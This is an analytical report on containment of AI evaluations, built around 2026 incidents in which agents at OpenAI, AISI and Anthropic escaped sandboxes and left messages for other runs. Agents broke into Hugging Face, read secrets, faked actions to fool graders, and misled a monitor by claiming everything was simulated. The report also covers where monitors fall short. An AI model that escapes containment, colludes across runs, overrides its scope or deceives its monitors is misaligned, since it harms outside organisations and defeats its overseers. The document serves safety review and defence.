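People can also complete a review on time without questioning anything. When Anthropic's monitors flagged training environments, some human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and left flawed environments in use. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A team that has repeatedly approved the same default will find it easy to approve it again, particularly if refusing would delay a test.

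Frequent policy revisions do not guarantee a review of test environments either. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, far more often than any law requires. Its published summaries of the first four cover matters such as the definition of a threshold and the choice of external reviewers, but none mentions the environments in which it tests its models.

A scheduled review can even delay action. An engineer who begins to doubt a default in February may wait for the March review, and a manager may cite that review as a reason not to stop a test now. This could happen with a default like AISI's open connection, which the institute knew about and had once judged acceptable. The written entry for each default should therefore let anyone bring the review forward, and its expiry condition should take effect if the review date passes without a decision. Teams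 then have a reason to hold the review promptly, because they lose testing time if they put it off.

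## Near misses as the trigger

An engineer who starts to doubt a containment default between scheduled reviews has usually noticed something specific, such as a strange line in a log. A near miss is often the earliest evidence that a safety assumption is wrong. It also comes from the environment itself, whereas a capability score describes only the model. If someone has to review the default after a near miss, the review can happen within days. OpenAI had several such warnings in the two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff acted on some of them but kept running hacking tests with the same shared package service.

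### Which events should count

Engineers see protections fail in small ways all the time, so not every near miss can require someone to act. An evaluator needs a short list of those that do, which someone on call can apply without first working out the cause. Four kinds of events from 2026 would belong on it.

| Event | Assumption it puts in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a network address that should be closed to it | The environment is isolated | OpenAI's agents reached the internet from training runs in May |
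| A model probes systems outside its scope | The model cannot attack them, or would not | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network in June |
| A task turns out to have no permitted solution | The model can succeed without leaving its scope | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks |
| A monitor or filter turns out to be off | Someone would notice misbehaviour, or a filter would block it | Anthropic left its filters off contractors' conversations for eleven months |

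An unsolvable task can count as a near miss even before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's trouble with its package service began with one. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked the package service in an unsuccessful attempt to get online. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Within a day, other agents had found such notes and begun to write their own.

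An evaluator can often find broken tasks without running a risky test. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of METR's investigation, cites their estimate that this is true of about 30–40% of the target programs. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, so someone should check it before the next run, but the current run need not stop.

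It can be hard to tell a near miss from an incident. On 26 May, agents in a different OpenAI training run, which had controlled web access, found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and then a small program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July attack, and the harm seems to have been slight, but the agents were already using strangers' accounts at a real company. Staff should be able to report such an event without first classifying it, and the default should be reviewed because a protection failed, whichever label applies.

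### From observation to review

A near miss leads to a review only if people complete every step between them:

1. Someone notices the event, or a monitor flags it, and that person or the monitor saves the record of the run.
2. The person who saw it enters it in a log that people outside the team can read. The entry states what happened and need not explain why.
3. Whoever is on duty checks the entry against a written list of severe events, and takes any match to someone who has the authority to stop the run.
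4. That person stops the run, restricts it or lets it continue, and writes down the reason.
5. The owner of the containment default decides whether the event refutes the safety assumption behind it. If it does, the approval lapses in every environment that relies on the same assumption.

Stopping a run and reviewing a default are separate decisions. An organisation can stop a run promptly, repair the fault and restart under the same assumption that just failed.

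### OpenAI's warnings, May to July

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn what the board meant |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, repaired it and rebuilt it |
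| 7 July | No new sign | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | Investigated, and began stopping the runs the same day |

The first failure was in reporting. In late May, the internal team that saw the agents observed two things that should be on any list of near misses. The on-call staff of 27 June knew about the message board and had found that agents were using the package service both to leave messages and as a route into the network. Yet when leaders dealt with the security incident of 5 July, they did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. At least two groups at OpenAI had seen the central features of the July attack by the end of June, but the people in charge of responding to incidents had not put them together.

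OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. The agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network, which was not part of the task. The responders may have thought the scan was explained once they traced it to a hacking test, since models in such tests do scan networks, but they still needed to ask whether this scan was within scope.

The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff revoked the agents' credentials, removed a credential that many research workloads had shared, blocked the known flaws and reported them to the software's developer. Some of this worked, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But agents got onto the internet again by another route just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. According to OpenAI, the rebuild had wiped the message board only as a side effect, and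 agents soon made a new one.

The responders had repaired the faults, but the tests still depended on agents not finding more. Reviewing the default would have meant asking whether agents trained to find security flaws should share any internet-connected service. OpenAI answered that question after 20 July by removing the package service from this research environment.

The delay also affected the models, because OpenAI trained the research model that drove the attack during the weeks when its agents had an unintended message board and internet access. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the labs' responses, describes this as a feedback loop of misaligned behaviour. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, the model might have had less practice at using one by the July tests.

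Even on 19 July, responders did not begin to halt the ExploitGym runs until 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI may have had other warnings. In a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access. The letter also quotes an OpenAI employee, via Time magazine, as saying that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If so, staff may have come to regard such incidents as normal, which would make them less likely to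 report them.

All this is easier to see afterwards. In June, nobody knew the agents would attack an outside company, and on-call staff handle many alerts that come to nothing. OpenAI seems undecided about how much of this is hindsight. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says "should have".

### The 30-minute rule

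On 18 August, OpenAI announced a rule that shifts the burden of proof. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that monitors alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation. By contrast, the run on 27 June continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it.

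The technical report of 26 August describes a narrower rule, in which the first 30 minutes are a goal and the duty to pause applies only to the most severe alerts, such as the violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI pages staff at any hour for those alerts. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

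The rule would have made a large difference on 19 July if the first alert had counted as severe. Responders would have had to clear it or pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Whether the rule would have helped on 27 June is less certain. Responders could not have called that alert false, because they had confirmed that agents were behind the scan. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, and the June alert came from a general security tool. The outcome would have depended on whether someone classed a network scan as severe.

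An hour from detection to pause is fast enough for some attacks, such as the one at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised process to administrator access across several clusters. An hour is too slow for others, such as the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 published, which 15 systems installed in about an hour.

OpenAI is also writing an escalation protocol for misaligned behaviour. It will list the events that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents in different runs. It will also specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. Under such a protocol, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it, and a named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. But the published outline ends with restoring the affected activity, and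 does not require anyone to look for other environments that depend on the failed assumption.

### The cost of false alarms

A rule like this is tolerable only if most alerts are quick to clear, because real incidents are rare and nearly all alerts will be false. Suppose that a fraction *r* of runs contain a real incident, that the monitor catches a fraction *s* of those, and that it also flags a fraction *f* of harmless runs. The probability that an alert is real is then

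*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Suppose one run in 10,000 has an incident, and a monitor catches 90% of incidents with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 runs there will be ten incidents, of which the monitor catches nine, and about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. At 15 minutes each, clearing the false alarms will take staff about 250 hours.

Pausing can still be the right response. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, and a pause would prevent the harm, pausing is worthwhile when the harm would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as the pause. In this example the factor is about 112. Delaying an evaluation by half an hour is minor compared with a break-in at another company, so an evaluator could accept these odds. Pausing a large training run is far more expensive, which gives a developer a reason to limit the rule to severe alerts.

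The greater danger is that people stop believing the alerts. Someone who has cleared a hundred false alarms in a row will expect the next one to be false too, and Anthropic has found that reviewers dismissed genuine flags in this way. A second monitor can reduce the load. If it reviews the 1,009 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones but only 5% of the false ones, staff receive about 58 alerts, eight of them real. However, the two monitors together miss about two incidents in ten. This calculation assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when both are language models reading the same misleading reasoning.

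Near misses that do not call for an immediate pause can go into the log. If an agent tries a blocked address once and gives up, there is little reason to call someone at night. If such attempts double from one month to the next, the owner of the default should know.

### AISI's earlier signals

AISI had its own warnings. It published its study of cheating in cyber evaluations on 21 July, four days before its agents began to act out of scope and a week before it found out. In the study, AISI warned that more capable models might find unforeseen ways to cheat, or work harder to hide what they did.

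One case in the study went beyond cheating on a task. CyberScoop reports that a model could have gained access to AISI's evaluation system if the institute had not been monitoring it. AISI said no data had leaked and nothing was damaged, and it added more controls to its internal systems. This was a near miss in the strict sense, because monitoring worked where other protections might have failed.

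AISI's response resembled OpenAI's on 5 July. It sensibly strengthened the systems that the model had approached. But the episode was also evidence about a different default, the cyber ranges' open internet connection. If a model will go after its evaluator's own systems to get a better score, the evaluator has less reason to trust it with such a connection. The ranges still had one when the July tests began. AISI must have known of the episode by 21 July, so it had at least four days, and possibly much longer, to recognise this.

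UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an undated post that was online before the July tests, describes an experiment that served as a broader warning. Researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and told it to find out as much as it could about where it was. They blocked outside network access except for a relay to the language models the agent needed. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the full name of the employee running it, and reconstructed a history of the institute's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but each time the agent found another way to recover the same information, including by bypassing a relay they had added to hide the institute's addresses.

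The researchers had asked for this behaviour, so the result was a finding rather than a near miss. It still deserved the same treatment, because it showed that professional sandbox builders could not predict what an agent would do inside a sandbox. AISI concluded that agents might leak sensitive information to outside services, which many of its evaluations have to use, and that an agent may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Readers could have learned a lot from the post about threats to AISI's data, but it does not discuss the possibility that an agent might attack those services, and it gave readers no particular reason to consider harm to third parties.

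### One disclosure, another company's search

A failure at OpenAI, announced on July 21, prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 old runs that month. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed in August while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR. The missed runs included the January incident, Anthropic's earliest.

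The company then searched about 481 million records, including training environments, logs from subordinate agents and evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for traces of internet access such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Seven runs out of 9.2 million is about one in 1.3 million, so almost all the flagged records were harmless.

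The second, wider search was also better designed. The first covered only runs that staff believed could have reached the internet, but a mistaken belief about internet access had caused the incidents. The second started from traces that a connection would leave, so it did not depend on what staff believed about the environment.

OpenAI's announcement did not have the same effect everywhere. Four days after it, AISI's agents began to act out of scope over an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, so the case may have looked unlike AISI's. But OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models in AISI's tests, as one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, which was direct evidence against relying on Sol's restraint. Evaluators therefore learn most from another organisation's near miss by asking which of their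 own assumptions it contradicts, even if their environment looks different.

The chain of disclosures also depended on luck. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, because otherwise the failures inside OpenAI would not have become known. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own network, Anthropic might have had no reason to search in July, and the warnings from May and June would probably have stayed private too.

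### Confidential reporting in aviation

Airlines once had the same problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not hear of it.

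In 1976, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report things that nearly went wrong. NASA runs the system, so the reports do not go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish the people who write them. NASA removes the names before adding a report to a public database, and issues alerts about hazards. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who file them, and it waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

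*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that data from reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry is used both to review individual cases and to analyze trends. A similar system could have helped with the package service. If an OpenAI engineer had reported in May that agents were leaving one another messages in shared infrastructure, AISI might have learned two months before its own tests that agents in separate runs can cooperate.

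Anonymity is harder to provide in AI than in aviation. There are many airlines and hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Anyone in the field could guess the source of a report about agents on a hacking benchmark with a shared package service. A reporting body could wait and publish several similar cases together, but that would delay the warning. It would also have to protect employees who file reports from their employers, who may regard the details as trade secrets.

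Voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is, in aviation or in AI, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. A pilot's mistake may leave little trace unless the pilot describes it. An agent's run normally leaves a record, so AI developers can partly make up for missing reports by searching past runs, even months later, as Anthropic did.

### What the reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Only California's law was in force that month. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws define the term identically, and argue that even the attack on Hugging Face may not meet that definition.

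Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe of the size that SB 53 defines. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the first of these conditions uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR has since found that they did. At least a fifth of the agents whose records it examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained faked actions, apparently small tests of the technique. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the automated grader, not a person. Lawyers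 would have to decide whether a grader is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring". The final condition is the hardest to meet because the harm was limited and far short of mass injury.

These laws almost certainly do not require developers to report near misses, since it is only arguable that they require reporting a break-in at another company. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in May or scanned its network in June, and neither event clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. AISI is not a developer, so the laws would not have required it to report the attempt on its evaluation system.

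The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which a developer should report within five days of learning of them. That could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it is unclear how far the duty extends to an unreleased model in a test. The code does not require developers to report near misses, but it lists them among the possible reasons to reassess a safety framework before the yearly reassessment is due, if they suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. Of these rules, the code comes closest to using near misses as a review trigger, but the review covers the whole framework rather than a particular test environment.

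Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report whatever is most likely to change understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that have harmed no one. They object that present laws require developers to settle difficult questions about deception and risk before reporting, even though reports are meant to provide the evidence for settling them. To limit the burden, they suggest a brief initial notice, with details after the company has dealt with the problem, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

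A broader reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for near misses, because a company that monitors less will have fewer events to report. In May, OpenAI's team could report the message board only because someone had noticed it. Arnold and Llerena see the same risk in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without specifying how thorough the assessments must be. A duty to report near misses would therefore need to come with a minimum standard of monitoring.

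### Independent investigation

A company that investigates its own near misses may stop at the explanation that is easiest to fix. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that developers log every case of an agent acting against its users' or developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 such cases in a May 2026 report, including sandbox escapes and attempts to cover tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied information for that report, so these warnings were available to them two months before the July disclosures.

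METR wants investigators to find out what the agents were trying to achieve, whether they would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, which METR accepts could take weeks or months.

Its investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol had taken part in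 the attack and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues helped correct this first public explanation, finding that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's own summary, published the same day as their findings, likewise describes agents that already had the answers but judged that the grader might reject them. An evaluator who believed the first explanation might only guard the answers more closely, which would have done little to stop these agents.

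Blumenthal objects that OpenAI dictated the terms and, citing The New York Times, that it allowed data from only one week. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* commented that no other industry would call such a report independent, because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the first data proved insufficient, and might have been protecting research secrets. The investigators acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

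For the study of near misses, the choice of questions mattered more than the shortness of the visit. The period covered left out the sightings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. It included the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July, but the questions were about what the agents did and didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

Anthropic has since given METR broader terms. Their eight-week agreement can be extended, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, granted METR access voluntarily. In a later article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena call for a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify after serious incidents, and could bring in groups such as METR. Such a body could ask OpenAI's on-call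 staff why they let the run continue on 27 June.

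## Carrying out the review and deciding what to change

When a review begins, someone has to decide whether tests continue during it. The decision depends on what would happen if the assumption in doubt were false. Tests should stop if a false assumption would mean the model could reach real people or organisations. At a routine quarterly review with no sign of trouble, tests can continue as long as quick checks, such as trying to reach the internet from a test machine, give the expected results.

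A pause should cover everything that depends on the doubtful assumption. If a new model crosses a capability threshold, weaker models can keep using the old environment, but if engineers find that a supposedly offline machine is online, they have to stop every model on it.

After the July incidents, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and had restarted both by the end of August. OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access in the affected research environment. It kept ExploitGym switched off and did not let even lower-risk cyber tests restart automatically.

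A two-month pause also carries a safety risk, because developers may keep training and using models whose abilities nobody is measuring. An evaluator can reduce that risk by keeping a fully offline environment ready, so that some testing continues while staff review the other environments.

### What each permission is for

The team that wants to restart lists everything the model may reach or do, and records which part of the test requires each item. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations adopting AI agents to limit permissions to the minimum for the approved task and require human approval for high-impact actions. The advice on permissions suits evaluators well, but human approval is difficult on a cyber range, where attacks are the task. Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 2,000 actions in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, and nobody could have approved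 each one without changing the test.

AISI had granted internet access partly for downloading tools and partly for realism. The agents misused their ability to open accounts, send email and submit code to strangers' projects. Downloading tools doesn't require any of those permissions, so only realism could justify them.

Agents needed to read from OpenAI's package service to install software, but the shared credentials OpenAI had given them also let them write files there. According to OpenAI, the agents built their first message board with those credentials and did not have to exploit any flaw. A reviewer who had listed "write to the package service" as a permission would have struggled to find a reason to allow it.

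The same question applies to each filter. A hacking test requires switching off the hacking filters, but it is no reason to switch off the biological weapons filters.

AISI now requires teams to justify internet access. Before July, anyone who wanted to close the connection on a cyber range would have needed a reason. OpenAI also promised in August to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

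### Four settings for internet access

| Setting | What the model can reach | What the evaluator relies on | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The simulated network only | The machines are really offline | Engineers can install the tools beforehand |
| Approved destinations | A short list of outside services | No listed service gives access to anything else | The tools are hard to predict |
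| Cached content | Copies of software and web pages saved in advance | The store never passes a request on to a live site | The task needs documentation or research |
| Open access with live monitoring | The whole internet | The monitor stops a harmful action before it takes effect | Only the live internet can answer the question |

Anthropic asks partners to use the first setting by default for cyber evaluations. This setting allows only one outside connection, to the model's own API, which the evaluator's software uses to reach the model. Partners should keep the access keys outside the environment.

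A list of approved destinations should specify what the model may do at each one. Much of AISI's incident took place on GitHub, where agents left messages for one another and one submitted malicious code. Many engineers would approve GitHub because programmers get software there, and a list that allowed full use of the site would have permitted all of this activity. GitHub's entry on the list should allow downloads but not logging in or posting. Each approved service also becomes part of the barrier, as OpenAI's package service did, so it needs its own entry in the containment record.

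Cached content is safer if the cache serves only stored copies. In May, OpenAI agents used strangers' access tokens through a service called WebCache, which passed their requests on to the live Hugging Face site. Under OpenAI's new rules, high-risk work may use only a cached service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research work needs case-by-case approval to use the service, including for fetching live pages. A reviewer should therefore check whether any request can reach a live site, whatever the service is called.

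Stored copies can also make a test more accurate. Every model gets the same material, so scores stay comparable, and the evaluator can leave out published solutions.

Evaluations with open internet access depend the most on monitoring. Before agreeing to such access for an unreleased model, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave their scope. In an offline environment, any outside connection is a violation that a simple network rule can catch, but on the open internet the monitor has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary download. It also has to stop harmful actions before they happen, because nobody can recall a sent email or a software package that strangers have installed. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage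 in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

Whichever setting the reviewer chooses, a single barrier may fail. Anthropic acknowledged that before July it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI now restricts network access for high-risk workloads at two separate layers, the sandbox and the cluster of machines that hosts it. It also has controls meant to keep a workload from changing its own network boundary.

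The benefit depends on how independent the layers are. If each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing during an evaluation, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If one in ten failures has a cause that defeats both layers, that chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Reviewers can look for such causes in services that both layers have to let through, such as a shared package service.

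In October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance that urges developers to harden their sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes during model tests.

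### What a tighter setting hides

The main objection to these restrictions is that a real attacker faces none of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. Removing internet access may lower that bound. A developer who mistakes the result for the most the model can do may then release the model with too little protection.

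Outsiders disagreed about whether AISI's choice was defensible. *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes online critics who thought the models obviously should not have had open internet access, particularly after OpenAI's incident. According to the title, the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the evaluation.

Open internet access doesn't always make a score more accurate, though. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure whether a model can develop an attack by itself, but its agents went online to look for solutions. A flag obtained from someone else's answer is little evidence of that skill. Scores can therefore be too high with an open connection as well as too low with a closed one.

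An evaluator can estimate the size of the second error without reopening a connection. Records of earlier runs with open access contain the agents' downloads and searches, so staff can count how many successful attempts depended on something the new setting would not supply. Comparing scores between the two settings takes far more data. If the true success rates were 60% with open access and 45% without, an evaluator would need about 170 runs in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AISI's July evaluation had 122 runs, divided among seven models.

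Evaluators can partly compensate by allowing more attempts or more tokens, which brings out more of a model's ability without giving it access to anything more. More reasoning may also make a model more likely to stray, so evaluators should try this only in a closed environment.

Some abilities will still go unmeasured. A sealed cyber range can't show whether a model would win over a real software maintainer, and AISI's incident revealed behaviour that such a range would have missed. AISI and Anthropic have since reproduced similar behaviour in simulations. These put no outsider at risk, but their results are harder to interpret because a model may act differently when it thinks the situation is fake. That uncertainty is a loss, but avoiding it would mean experimenting on people who have not agreed to take part.

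### Stopping a run without changing the ability

Provider filters are a poor way to contain a hacking test. When Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through the filters on its released models, the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They also flagged more than 40% of the models' turns. Those filters would have stopped the tests near the start.

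A scope monitor is a separate program that looks for departures from a list of the targets and actions the test permits, so it allows an attack on the simulated company. The model keeps its full abilities and tools. Until the monitor intervenes, the run is the same as an unmonitored one, unless the model knows about the monitor and adjusts to it.

Anthropic asks partners to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end the exercise and alert a person if the model leaves its scope. In Anthropic's own evaluations, the monitor checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any such action before it runs, then ends the task. AISI has also added real-time monitoring to its evaluations.

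Ending the task after a blocked action is important because otherwise the model can try again. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool, blocks a dangerous action but lets the agent continue. In the replay, it would have blocked 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions. Suppose an attack needs five actions, each with a 34% chance of getting through. If the first block ends the run, the attack has a 0.34⁵ chance of succeeding, or about 0.5%. If the model may try each step up to ten times, its chance of passing a single step is 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%, and the whole attack succeeds about 92% of the time.

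That calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every attempt as independent. Anthropic saw Mythos 5 try to get around the blocks with simple variations, which auto mode often blocked too. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have largely stopped the attack. Still, an evaluator who ends the run doesn't have to depend on auto mode to block further attempts.

Nobody knows whether the model would have solved the task properly in a stopped run, so the run can't be counted as a success or a failure. The evaluator can report a range instead. Mythos 5 left its scope in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. If a monitor had stopped those nine, and the model had succeeded in 17 of the other 34, its success rate would lie between 17/43 and 26/43, or 40% and 60%. If the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator should find out why the monitor stopped so many runs. The task may be broken, or the monitor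 may be flagging permitted attacks as violations.

Monitoring has to work differently during training, because a model that learns from its results may also learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified its monitor for reinforcement learning so that it would not encourage this.

### How well the monitors work

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested monitors by replaying the incidents.

| Monitor | Tested on | Result |
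|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reasoning monitors | The Hugging Face incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| OpenAI's auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands | Some of the runs from that incident | Flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run |
| Anthropic's live blocking monitors | Anthropic's incidents | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Mythos 5, the internal research model and Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked 66%, 7% and 55% of actions respectively |
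| Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | The same three models | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the other two |

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on false claims in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

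At least one monitor should still see the model's reasoning. The offline monitor caught the internal research model only because its reasoning mentioned the harm it had done. Its actions alone raised no flag. An evaluator can run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond if either version raises an alarm, though this produces more false alarms. A rule that ends the run on any unapproved connection is also useful, because no argument from the model can change the result.

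Auto mode probably did poorly on the research model for a simpler reason. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the monitor's instructions permitted. A list of permitted addresses would have given the monitor a firmer basis for judging the run.

These tests are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. The developers tested their own monitors on incidents they already understood, and OpenAI had improved its reasoning monitors with hindsight. OpenAI calls its auto-review results preliminary, and Anthropic's tests cover only three incidents. Replaying an incident can't show how often a monitor would stop harmless runs, or what a model would do if it learned to expect a monitor.

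A better test is to stage violations and see which ones the monitors catch. AISI ran a similar exercise before its incident, described in its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Staff set AI agents to attack a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same detection systems. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials. OpenAI is adding automated probes that will regularly test whether its controls work.

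### Verifying the new setting

Anthropic wants partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is configured as intended. Before starting the runs, they should also have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this test closely, with the internet disconnected and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

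AISI's exercise took two weeks and cost less than £1,000 in model usage. Having models read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort the serious problems from a large number of exaggerated ones. Letting agents attack the running system gave more conclusive results. AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models change.

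AISI published these results on 7 July, less than three weeks before its agents began acting out of scope. The exercise was a search for ways an ordinary user could reach forbidden data. AISI had deliberately permitted the cyber ranges' internet connection, so even a perfect search for broken barriers would not have revealed it as a fault. Checking that barriers work therefore does not replace asking why the model has each permission.

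The review may also find more problems than the reviewers hoped. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, groups the findings of the company's red-teaming agents under three headings: escaping hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating across isolated tasks. OpenAI's agents had done similar things in July.

A reviewer should check the task as well as the sandbox. AISI and Anthropic both now call for checks that a task can be solved within scope. An engineer can confirm this by carrying out a known solution in the environment the model will use. But a task can become impossible during a run. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, detected this and tried to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The model tried to quit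 seven more times, but it also began to explore beyond the exercise and eventually broke into a real organisation's system. A reviewer should therefore make sure that the model can quit and that the run ends if the target goes down.

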